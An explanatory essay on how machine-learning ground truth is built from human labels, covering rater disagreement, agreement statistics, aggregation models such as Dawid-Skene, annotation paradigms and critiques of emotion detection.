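# Ground truth in human-centred machine learning: critiques and alternatives where no objective answer exists

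## What ground truth means and when it is in doubt

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A label is the answer assigned to one item of data, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan or "toxic" for a comment. Some labels record things that happened, but many record the opinion of a rater, a person who labels items, usually by choosing from a short list. Raters often label the same item differently, sometimes because of a slip or a hurried reading. When they judge qualities such as toxicity, distress, offence or helpfulness, they may disagree even if they read carefully and make no slips. It is then unclear which label is correct, or whether any single label is.

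### How a model uses labels

Supervised machine learning trains a model on labelled examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each example as one or more features (the model's inputs) together with a label. A filter for abusive comments, for instance, takes in the text and returns "toxic" or "not toxic". During training, a loss function measures how far each prediction is from its label, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce that distance.

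Computer scientists build an algorithm on one part of the human-labelled examples and test it on the rest, as Jaton describes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay that draws on 30 months among AI teams. If the model matches 90 labels out of 100, they report an accuracy of 90%. Because the same labelling exercise supplies both the training targets and the test answers, a model that copies a blind spot the raters shared will score well.

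Generative AI also depends on labels, although much of its training uses unlabelled text or images. Jaton points out that most commercial systems combine training on labelled and unlabelled data, and that developers need reference answers to evaluate either kind. People who compare two chatbot replies and mark the better one also produce labels.

### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. An analyst who thinks that a pale patch in an aerial photograph is a wheat field can send someone there to check. The dictionary's earliest example of this sense is a conference paper published in 1965, but Woodhouse found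 the term in US Central Intelligence Agency files from January and February 1964. In one of these files, ground truth included hourly weather reports, flash photographs and airport logs, which supplemented the data from the air.

The dictionary also gives a newer sense, a dataset that people consider accurate and reliable and use to calibrate a model. Machine learning adopted this sense.

Remote sensing specialists had their own doubts about the term. In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer wrote that collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and suggested "surface observations" as a better name. Woodhouse argues that the term is a colloquialism for what measurement standards call the accepted reference value, the best available figure, which has its own errors. In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) used simulations to show that an imperfect ground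 dataset can substantially bias a map's reported accuracy.

Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, observes that "ground" became a metaphor when the term reached machine learning, because the checking no longer refers to the surface of the Earth. When the labels are human judgements, the evidence that checking provides also changes. A surveyor who doubts a reading can go back with a better instrument, and a field visit gives a different and usually better kind of evidence than an aerial photograph. But a second rater who checks a toxicity label reads the same words as the first and forms another opinion.

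Some current definitions of ground truth are stronger than others. Google defines it as "Reality" and "The thing that actually happened", and gives the example of whether a student graduated within six years. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, report that the term commonly refers to datasets that people view as containing the true values of a concept. Google's definition fits the graduation example but not a toxicity dataset, which records opinions about comments, because no later event confirms those opinions.

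### Human-centred machine learning

Labels of this sort are common in human-centred machine learning. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, 2023) defines the field as a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation, from the first design of a system to criticism of it in use. Other researchers define the field by a value such as fairness, by methods such as interviews, or by an area of application such as health. Chancellor finds these definitions too narrow and returns to the older questions of what engineers can produce and what they should produce.

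Choosing labels is one of the technical steps that decide something about people. Chancellor, who works on detecting mental illness from social media posts, has sometimes framed a diagnosis as a yes-or-no state, with no place for relapse or recovery. This made the prediction task easier to state, but it also fixed the possible correct answers before any rater had seen a post.

### Three kinds of target

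How far a label deserves the name of ground truth depends on the target, meaning the thing that the model has to predict.

Some labels record facts that can be checked. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can wait and see who misses payments. Somebody has to decide how many missed payments count as a default, and the records may contain mistakes. But once the bank has settled the definition, two clerks who disagree about a borrower can check the account.

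**Facts known only through experts.** Whether a tumour is malignant is a matter of fact, but most people cannot tell from a scan, so developers use a specialist's reading as the label. Högberg and colleagues give this as a case where reference values are reliable enough only if they come from people with a high level of expertise. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, notes that experts also disagree with each other in medical imaging. If two radiologists give opposite readings, one of them is wrong. A biopsy may show which, although another expert has to read it.

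A construct is an abstract quality that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Some constructs, such as toxicity, have no independent check. A moderator deciding whether a comment is toxic could ask what the writer intended, how the person addressed felt, or what the site's rules forbid, and the answers may conflict. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow that on value-laden tasks such as hate speech, the true label itself may differ from one rater to another.

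A change of wording can turn a target that is a matter of record, such as whether a borrower defaulted, into a construct, such as whether the borrower was trustworthy. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for classrooms. Raters can count the words a student spoke, but they have to interpret a ten-second pause to label it as deep thought or distraction.

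### Nine raters and three comments

A small invented dataset shows the difficulty. Nine raters, six from group X and three from group Y, judge whether each of three comments is toxic. The groups might be speakers of two dialects, or people outside and inside the community that the comments mention.

| Comment | Group X: "toxic" | Group Y: "toxic" | All raters: "toxic" | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
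| A | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | Toxic |
| B | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | Not toxic |
| C | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 9 | Not toxic |

Most training methods expect one answer for each item, so developers use an aggregation rule to turn several raters' answers into one. The most familiar rule is majority vote, in which the answer that more than half of the raters gave becomes the gold label, the single label that stays in the dataset. Here the gold labels are "toxic", "not toxic" and "not toxic".

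Comments B and C now look identical, but the raters answered them differently. Everyone in group Y called comment B toxic, and no one in group X did. One third of each group called comment C toxic, so knowing a rater's group does not help predict their answer to it. A model that flags comment B will be marked wrong in testing, even though everyone in group Y would have flagged it too. Because group X holds six of the nine places, group Y loses every vote on which group X is united.

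Some rules for combining raters' answers can produce a label that most of the raters did not choose. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments for which raters chose among 28 emotion categories. Five raters read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, including gratitude, admiration, and a combination of excitement and joy. The published dataset kept any emotion that at least two raters had chosen. Only "approval" met that threshold, with two of the five raters, so it became the gold label.

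Kucharski compares this with Francis Galton's account of a livestock competition, in which the average of hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox came within a pound of its true weight, 1,198 pounds. The organisers could weigh the ox, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether averaging opinions about an emotion brings the result closer to a correct answer.

### Measuring agreement

Teams that collect labels commonly report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. The purpose, according to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), is to assess whether the labelling process is reproducible. A plain percentage makes the raters look better than they are, since people who answered at random would still match some of the time, and would match more often if one label were much commoner than the other. Researchers therefore correct for chance. Fleiss' kappa, which the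 statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, does this for any fixed number of raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance.

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label. Nine raters form 36 pairs. All 36 match on comment A, so its agreement is 1. On comment B, the three raters who said "toxic" form 3 matching pairs and the six who said "not toxic" form 15, so 18 of the 36 pairs match and agreement is 0.5. Comment C also gives 0.5. The average over the three comments is 0.667.

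Expected agreement depends on how often the raters used each label overall. They gave 27 answers, of which 15 were "toxic" and 12 "not toxic". If each answer were a random draw in those proportions, two answers would both be "toxic" with probability (15/27)², or 0.3086, and both "not toxic" with probability (12/27)², or 0.1975. Together these make 0.506. So:

κ = (0.667 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.33

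A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The nine raters' kappa is about one-third.

Standards differ on whether 0.33 is a poor result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says researchers generally accept labels when agreement is above 0.6, and Thomas and colleagues cite a traditional scale on which anything under 0.4 is poor. Studies of subjective judgements often fall below both thresholds. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read when they judge which of two responses is better, reports 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that also handles missing answers. It describes this score as fair and in the usual range for subjective tasks. The nine raters would score 0.35 on the same coefficient.

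Kappa is a reasonable guide to consistency. If a team rewrites its definition of toxicity and kappa on the same comments rises from 0.33 to 0.6, the raters are applying the new definition more uniformly. Thomas and colleagues recommend using kappa as a prompt to find out where and why raters disagree, and object to treating a figure such as 0.8 as a pass mark.

Kappa does not show who disagreed. The formula uses only the number of raters who chose each label, so shuffling the answers to comment B among the nine raters would leave kappa at 0.33. A low value also does not identify the cause of the disagreement, which James says may be vague instructions, too little training or the subjectivity of the task. High values can mislead too, because tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement.

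The balance of labels also affects kappa. Within group X, observed agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.64. Within group Y, observed agreement is almost as high, at 0.78, but kappa is only 0.36. Group Y answered "toxic" seven times out of nine, so more of its agreement would be expected by chance. Three comments are far too few for a real study, and James advises researchers to report a confidence interval with any such figure.

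Agreement among raters is not evidence that they measured the right thing. Thomas and colleagues describe raters who count students as engaged when they raise a hand. These raters could agree almost perfectly and still miss every engaged student who is quiet. Similarly, all nine raters called comment A toxic, but they may all have overlooked that its author was quoting an insult in order to object to it.

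How a developer should handle comment B depends on what its label is supposed to be. On the traditional view, the comment has one correct label, and either group X or group Y got it wrong. One critique from human-computer interaction is that people make meaning by interacting with one another, so the text alone contains no toxicity for a model to detect. Some scholars argue that people construct every ground truth, including the bank's and the radiologist's, through choices that could have been different. Researchers who draw on the social sciences treat the nine answers as measurements and ask for evidence that they measure toxicity. Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep raters' differing labels in the data and use them, for example as a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose each answer. Others first ask why the panel had six people from group X and three from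 group Y.

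## The view that one correct label exists and disagreement is error

On the traditional view, the nine raters' answers to comment B are evidence about a hidden fact, and aggregating them is a way to estimate it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection across Arabic dialects, describes this view, that each item has one correct label and disagreement is noise, as the assumption behind most labelled datasets.

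Researchers have criticised the assumption since at least 2015, but most datasets still follow it. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets of hate speech and similar abuse and found that most reduce several answers to one label. In 48 of them the creators used a simple majority rule, in 27 they brought in extra raters, and in nine they discarded items on which raters disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) still calls majority vote the dominant strategy. The method has also spread to machine raters. The protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) has eleven language models label each item and keeps the most frequent answer as an approximation of ground truth.

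### The case for a single label

A single label is useful in practice. A moderation system has to leave a comment up or take it down, and two teams can compare their models only if they test them against the same answers. Pooling several raters' answers also removes many careless errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With nine such raters, it is right about 98% of the time.

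The best-known evidence for pooling comes from Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They recruited untrained raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label material that experts had already labelled. The raters worked on five language tasks:

- scoring the emotions in news headlines
- scoring how similar two words are
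- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- deciding which of two events came first
- choosing which sense of "president" a passage used.

Snow and colleagues collected ten answers per item and paid $25.82 for all 21,690 labels. The raters' average word-similarity scores correlated with the established scores at 0.952, compared with 0.958 in an earlier study. When raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote matched the expert label for 89.7% of pairs, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts.

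The vote of ten untrained raters on the sense of "president" differed from the expert label in only one of 177 examples. That example was a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, which the expert label marked as "head of a company". Nine of the ten raters correctly disagreed. Some disagreement is error, and a vote can correct it even when the expert made the error.

The headline task is closer to toxicity labelling, and its results are harder to interpret. On average, four untrained raters together agreed with the experts as well as one expert did, although for fear even ten were not enough. But agreement was measured against the average score of the other experts, and a single expert's scores for anger correlated with that average at only 0.46. Untrained raters can reproduce an expert average whether or not a headline has a true level of anger.

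### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives every rater equal weight, although some are more accurate than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. Its model estimates each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the true answer.

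In the model, each item has a hidden true label and each rater has an error table, which lists how often the rater gives each answer when a particular label is true. For example, one rater might call 90% of toxic comments toxic, but also 20% of harmless ones. The model also includes each label's prevalence, or how common it is among the items.

Anyone who had the true labels could fill in the error tables by counting mistakes, and anyone who had the tables could work out the most probable labels. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two:

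1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, count how often each rater gave each answer, and fill in the error tables and the prevalence.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a label is true is proportional to its prevalence multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example with three raters and two categories, where 20% of items belong to category 1.

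| Rater | Says "1" when 1 is true | Says "1" when 2 is true | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

Category 1 wins the vote by two to one. The model compares these two products:

Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

Category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 divided by the sum of the two, or 0.11. The first two raters often say "1" when it is wrong, whereas the third rarely misses a true 1. Even if the categories were equally common, the probability of category 1 would be only 0.34.

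Raters who make consistent mistakes are still useful. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who is always wrong provides as much information as one who is always right, because the model can reverse the answers. A rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth has no effect on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the method fails if too many raters are consistently wrong, because it then cannot separate the truth from the errors.

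In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each item. In their model, GLAD, a rater gives the correct answer with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the easiness of the item. On the hardest items β is close to zero, and even the best rater does no better than chance. Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs, asking raters to tell smiles of enjoyment from social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote.

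The 1979 Dawid-Skene model often has only a small advantage over majority vote. A tutorial at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, reported that it recovered about 93% of the gold labels in a dataset of sentence pairs, three percentage points more than voting. Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, cite earlier work in which many elaborate methods did no better than a vote on datasets with five or more answers per item. Dawid-Skene is still a standard starting point, and Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call it "justifiably popular" in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, which extends the model.

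### Why agreement does not establish quality

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to argue that agreement scores are a poor test of a dataset. Two raters who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time will both be wrong on 4% of items, which an agreement score counts as successes.

Accurate raters can also have a low kappa, because kappa falls when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of items had the same true label, two raters who were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a kappa of only about 0.25.

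Passonneau and Carpenter studied the meanings of 45 English words, with about 1,000 sentences for each. Trained students had already chosen a dictionary sense for the word in each sentence, and for 20 of the words their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.5. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 answers per sentence from untrained raters online and applied the Dawid-Skene model. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the resulting labels had an estimated probability of being correct above 0.99. Each label produced this way cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for each of the students' labels.

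This is good evidence that low agreement among a few raters need not make a dataset useless. The study also includes a case where neither set of raters was obviously careless. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the student chose the sense of filling a need, while the most common answer online was the sense of satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary dropped the second sense, so the disagreement probably came from the distinction in the list of options.

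Passonneau and Carpenter argue that word meanings have one correct answer because usage is a convention, so the ground truth comes from consensus among the people who speak the language. The same argument could apply to toxicity within a community that shares a standard. But if two groups have different conventions about the words in a comment, there is no single consensus for a model to recover.

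### Comments B and C under the model

A simplified version of Dawid-Skene shows where such high probabilities come from. Suppose that every rater is right 80% of the time, whichever label is true, and that a comment is equally likely to be toxic or not before anyone reads it. Comments B and C each received three "toxic" answers and six "not toxic" answers. If such a comment is toxic, three raters were right and six were wrong. If it is not toxic, six were right and three were wrong. So:

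P(toxic) = (0.8³ × 0.2⁶) / (0.8³ × 0.2⁶ + 0.2³ × 0.8⁶) = 1/65 ≈ 0.015

The formula uses only the number of votes, so both comments get the same result. It gives more than 98% confidence that comment B is not toxic, although everyone in group Y said it was.

That confidence depends partly on the model's assumption that only one label is true. Under this assumption, either six raters made mistakes or three did. The model leaves out the possibility that the two groups apply different standards and nobody made a mistake.

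The model also treats the errors as independent, so each vote counts as new evidence. But if the members of group X all share one reading of comment B, and the members of group Y all share another, the nine votes amount to two independent answers, one on each side, and the same formula gives a probability of 1/2.

The full model accounts for who gave each answer, but this does not help group Y. The procedure starts from the majority labels, under which comments B and C are not toxic. It therefore counts two mistakes in group X's 12 answers on these comments and four in group Y's six. One member of group Y called all three comments toxic, so that rater's answers no longer carry any information. When the procedure recalculates the labels, it marks both comments as certainly not toxic, and the numbers stop changing.

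If the procedure starts instead from the guess that comment B is toxic, it settles on that answer, although this solution fits the raters' answers 16 times less well. With more comments of the same kind, the better-fitting solution would still attribute group Y's difference to poor accuracy. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) argues that models of this type attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items. GLAD could classify comment B as difficult but would still give it one true label.

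Quality checks can have a similar effect before aggregation. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers 28 hate speech datasets, describes teams that compare raters' answers with a small set of expert labels and ignore every answer from raters who score too low. If the experts read comments like B as group X does, this check could remove group Y's answers from the dataset.

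Burrell and Schoenebeck tested some of these assumptions on seven real datasets with yes-or-no answers. They found strong evidence against a constant accuracy such as 80%. In a dataset of positive and negative tweets, the typical rater's accuracy differed by 38 percentage points between the two categories. Dawid-Skene allows for this difference, because its error tables treat each true label separately. But in most of the datasets, some items were harder than others with the same label, which the model does not allow for.

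To run these tests, Burrell and Schoenebeck had to assume that each item had an objectively correct answer, which they say does not suit every task. Dawid-Skene also assumes a shared truth, but statistical tests, such as one that Chew and colleagues propose, can help show whether raters have one.

### Truth by written rule

Another defence of the single label relies on a written rule rather than a hidden fact about toxicity. A developer can define what counts as toxic and ask raters to apply that rule. The correct label is then the one the rule implies, just as a parking offence is whatever the local regulations forbid.

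*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation that treats one label as correct prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinion. The paper considers neither better in general. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs labels that follow the policy.

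To compare the two, they randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
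| Control | Say whether it meets the criteria, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but its raters agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group, who gave their personal views. The high agreement therefore came from the detailed guidelines rather than from asking about criteria. The control and descriptive groups also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that raters with only a short definition fall back on their own opinions.

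With a written rule, two people who post the same comment are more likely to get the same treatment than with a majority vote, and a person whose comment is removed can find out which rule it broke. Users can also read the rule and argue against it, whereas a vote leaves no statement of the standard that the raters applied. Disagreement between raters becomes useful to the developer too, because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, it means either that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need more work.

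A rule can also make the majority's answer wrong. If comment B contains a slur that the policy forbids whatever the writer's intention, group Y was right and all six members of group X were wrong. If the policy allows the word in friendly use, and the comment was friendly, group X was right.

### Choosing the rule

Either policy could produce a kappa of 0.78. The score would show that raters had understood and followed the policy, but it would not help anyone choose between the two. Somebody has to decide whether friendly use of a slur is acceptable, and the label for every comment like B follows from that decision. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the process may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it.

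The choice may also change. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic hate speech. A comment can become acceptable or unacceptable on the day a policy changes, even though its words and readers are the same. Older labels then record what the company used to forbid, and a developer who wants to enforce the new policy has to review them.

Rules also leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgement. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, according to Röttger and colleagues. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) examined rules that experts had written for sorting sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit they claim, such as efficiency or safety. The experts wanted each sentence to have one category, and broke the three persuasive categories into nine yes-or-no criteria.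 But nearly half of the sentences that met at least one criterion fell into more than one category.

Rair and colleagues found that unstable judgements were concentrated in a few criteria, so better wording might fix some of the problem. But when a sentence claims two benefits, defining each more clearly will not make it belong to only one. The rule's author could add a tie-break, but would then be choosing which benefit matters more. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, two early critics of the single-truth assumption, go further and object to detailed guidelines in principle.

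The defence also covers only datasets whose creators wrote a rule that raters could apply. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 had no reported definition of hate speech, and 71 used a definition from earlier work. A definition alone may not be enough, since Röttger and colleagues' control group had one and reached a kappa of only 0.15. Where raters had little more than a definition to guide them, the gold labels are likely to be majority opinions, which a developer cannot defend as applications of a policy.

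## The view that meaning is made in interaction and cannot be detected

In the 2000s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, argued that people partly work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react. They concluded that emotion may provide neither a hidden fact nor a written rule for a label to match, although the traditional view requires one or the other. If so, a system built to detect the correct emotion from a face or a sentence may have no finished emotion to detect.

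### Affective computing

These researchers were responding to affective computing, which aims to build computers that recognise and respond to emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the field with her 1997 book, *Affective Computing*. She drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had studied people whose brain injuries reduced their capacity to feel and concluded that practical reasoning depends on emotion. Someone who cannot feel frustration, for instance, feels no pressure to stop weighing up two imperfect options and choose one.

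If emotion is part of intelligence, engineers have a reason to take it seriously. DePaula and Dourish explain in *Cognitive and Cultural Views of Emotions* that Picard argued computers with some emotional competence would be more efficient and effective to work with, because people use emotion when they deal with each other. Picard also held that nobody can know exactly how another person feels, so both people and computers have to infer it.

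The usual method of detecting emotion resembles other supervised learning. Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018) give a simplified example in *Emotional Biosensing*. Researchers play the sound of gentle ocean waves to participants and record signals from their bodies. If most participants show the same pattern, the researchers associate it with calm. They often also ask participants how they felt and treat the answers as a kind of ground truth. The eventual goal is a system that detects calm in daily life without asking anyone.

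There are good reasons to want such a system. Picard and Daily pointed out in 2005 that people forget how they felt, struggle to put it into words, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Asking also interrupts the experience, whereas a sensor can take readings throughout a game or a lesson.

### Emotion as information

In the best-known critique, *Affect* (2005), Boehner, DePaula and colleagues proposed that designers should treat emotion as interaction rather than information. They set out the argument at length in *How emotion is made and measured* (2007).

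It begins with the history of the laboratory, drawing on the work of the historian Otniel Dror. Scientists became interested in emotion in the late 19th century, but their culture regarded emotion as feminine and out of control, and the laboratory as a place of reason. Physiological instruments let them avoid this conflict by turning an emotion such as fear into a line on a graph, which they could study instead. Experimenters also preferred subjects who produced clear emotions on demand, so the emotions they recorded were clear.

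Boehner and her co-authors conclude that scientists defined emotion as biological and measurable because they could not imagine another way to study it scientifically, not because they had found it to be so. The definition left out whatever was personal or varied between cultures and periods.

This history gives a reason to check what a definition leaves out before using it to design products for everyday life. It does not show that the measurements are wrong, since a method can have questionable origins and still work. Boehner and colleagues accept that science can produce useful knowledge even though it is part of a culture.

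Computing researchers then adopted this definition. In what the four researchers call the informational model, an emotion is a distinct state inside one person, and a system transmits it. The system succeeds if the emotion received is the same as the original. Somebody therefore has to establish what the person really felt, and in practice the evaluator makes the final decision.

Boehner and colleagues object that the evidence for the "real" emotion depends on the reports it is supposed to replace. To establish that heart rate indicates whether an experience is pleasant, researchers show people pictures, look for a pattern in their heart rates, and confirm it by asking how the pictures made them feel. They may then treat heart rate as the more trustworthy measure and self-report as flawed.

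Calibrating a new measure against an old one is normal, and the new one can turn out better, as thermometers did compared with judging hot and cold by touch. But thermometer readings also agree with other physical measurements, such as the point at which water freezes. If a person says "I was excited" and the sensor indicates fear, the calibration gives no reason to believe the sensor, because it was based on what people said.

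Evidence also comes from telephone systems designed to detect frustration in a caller's voice. Batliner and colleagues reviewed such systems, which did well in the laboratory, where actors performed the emotion, but poorly with real callers. Boehner and colleagues suggest that the actors used the same stereotyped cues that the designers had built into the systems. Using recordings of real callers might well improve the systems, but someone would have to decide which callers were frustrated, which is harder than labelling actors with a script.

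### The weak and strong cultural arguments

Boehner and colleagues distinguish two claims about culture. The weak claim is that emotions mean different things in different groups. A developer can accommodate this within the informational model by recruiting local raters, translating the labels and training a separate model for each group.

They defend a stronger claim, that culture helps produce emotions as well as interpret them. Their main example is *song*, an emotion that the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied on Ifaluk, an atoll in the western Pacific, and translated as "justifiable anger". People on Ifaluk may feel song when someone takes more than a fair share at a communal meal, shirks group work or fails to respect an elder. Adults warn noisy children that their behaviour might make others song. Song helps hold the community together because people behave well to avoid provoking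 it, whereas English speakers often think of anger as antisocial.

To feel song, a person has to know what a fair share is and see that someone has taken more. The expectation about sharing is part of the emotion, so a photograph of the angry person's face would leave out much of what makes it song. Boehner and colleagues say that in English, too, whether a tight chest and a raised pulse amount to anger, frustration or disappointment depends on how the person understands the situation. They even regard the line between an emotion and a stomach-ache as partly cultural.

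Proponents of this view do not deny that bodies react or that individuals have their own feelings. A person may start with a vague sensation, describe it to a friend as annoyance, hear the friend say it sounds more like hurt, and come to agree. An observer who then asks which emotion was there before the conversation may not get a definite answer.

The example of song only partly supports this argument. Lutz could describe when people feel song because the conditions are fairly stable, and an islander who had watched the meal could probably recognise it. A loan default also exists only because of social rules, yet a bank can record one. An observer may still be able to detect an emotion that people make together, but needs to know the situation and its norms, which a camera or a single sentence may not supply. Detection fails altogether only when the person has not yet settled what the feeling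 is.

Boehner and colleagues are more cautious than some summaries of their position suggest. They doubt that computers will ever fully understand emotions, but they do not claim to have refuted the informational model. They present the two models as different lenses, neither assumed in advance to be more correct, and accept that standardised measures may suit laboratory science.

### Designing for interpretation

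The two models lead to different products. Boehner and colleagues compare three pairs of systems that start from similar aims.

| Aim | System that identifies the emotion | System that leaves the interpretation to people |
|---|---|---|
| Add feeling to typed messages | FAIM sorts the sender's expression into one of seven states, such as "confused", and shows a matching cartoon | EmoteMail places a photo of the writer beside each paragraph and uses colour to show how long it took to write |
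| Study how players feel during a video game | Sensors record heart rate and other signals, which researchers match to profiles such as boredom or fun | Players pick up ambiguous sculpted objects as they play, and later explain their choices |
| Show the mood of an office | Miro turns average answers to a survey into a moving abstract painting | Affector links two neighbours' offices by video and distorts the picture according to rules the users set |

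Two of the four researchers had worked on both office systems. They first judged Miro by whether people could read the correct mood from its painting, in which yellow meant happy and blue meant sad, and found that people could not. But passers-by often stopped in pairs to discuss it. One told another that the display showed stress about grant deadlines. This was a misreading, because Miro had no information about deadlines, but it gave the listener a better idea of the office's mood than the painting did.

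They designed Affector to encourage that kind of conversation. It has no rule linking dim light or quick movement to a mood. The two users, who already know each other, decide what a blurred or colourless picture might mean.

On this view, designers evaluate a system by whether it helps people notice, interpret and reflect on what they feel, rather than whether it names the right emotion. Evaluators can still use objective data, but to start a discussion. For example, they might show a player the moment when the player's heart rate rose and ask what was happening, without deciding the answer in advance.

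Phoebe Sengers, one of the four, and the designer William Gaver extended the idea beyond emotion in *Staying open to interpretation* (2006). They argue that several meanings of a system, including competing ones, can usefully coexist, especially in homes and public places. Designers usually try to convey one clear meaning for a system and how to use it.

A system can fail even a standard this loose, although users can find some meaning in almost anything. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Gaver, Bowers and colleagues describe a sensor-based system that they put into people's homes to prompt interpretation. They judged that it had failed and compared it with earlier systems that had gone better. The signs of failure concerned engagement, reference, accommodation, and surprise and insight. These themes help a designer recognise a disappointing product, but they do not produce a score that another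 team could reproduce.

The evidence for Affector is also limited. In *Evaluating affector*, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues explain that the same people designed, used and evaluated it. They were well placed to describe living with it, but their experience is weak evidence of how strangers would experience it.

### Emotion sensors as consumer products

Companies sold emotion detection to the public. Howell and colleagues examined wearable devices such as Feel, a wristband that sorts emotions into categories like "joyful" and "distressed", and Moodmetric, which rates mood on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft advertised its Band as a device that "can know me better than I know myself".

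Howell and colleagues argue that products like Spire, a clip-on breath monitor, strip out context and give data too much authority over what people feel. Spire may suggest a short breathing exercise, which might be welcome on a hectic morning but badly misplaced during a family emergency, though the wearer's breathing could be much the same in both. Focusing on the wearer can also distract from causes of stress that no breathing exercise will change, such as poverty or discrimination.

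They acknowledge that some people benefit, including users who manage stress with Spire instead of medication. A device can be useful even if its categories are crude, because the wearer can ignore a reading that seems wrong. They recommend humility about what the data can show, and point to designs that invite people to interpret it, such as chocolate bars shaped like graphs of their laughter.

An employee whose manager sees the readings is in a weaker position than a wearer who can ignore them. European law mainly addresses cases like the employee's.

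### The science of facial expressions and the EU rules

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the ban took effect in February 2025.

The Act gives its reasons in *Recital 44*, one of its introductory paragraphs. The recital cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that identify or infer emotions, and lists their shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education.

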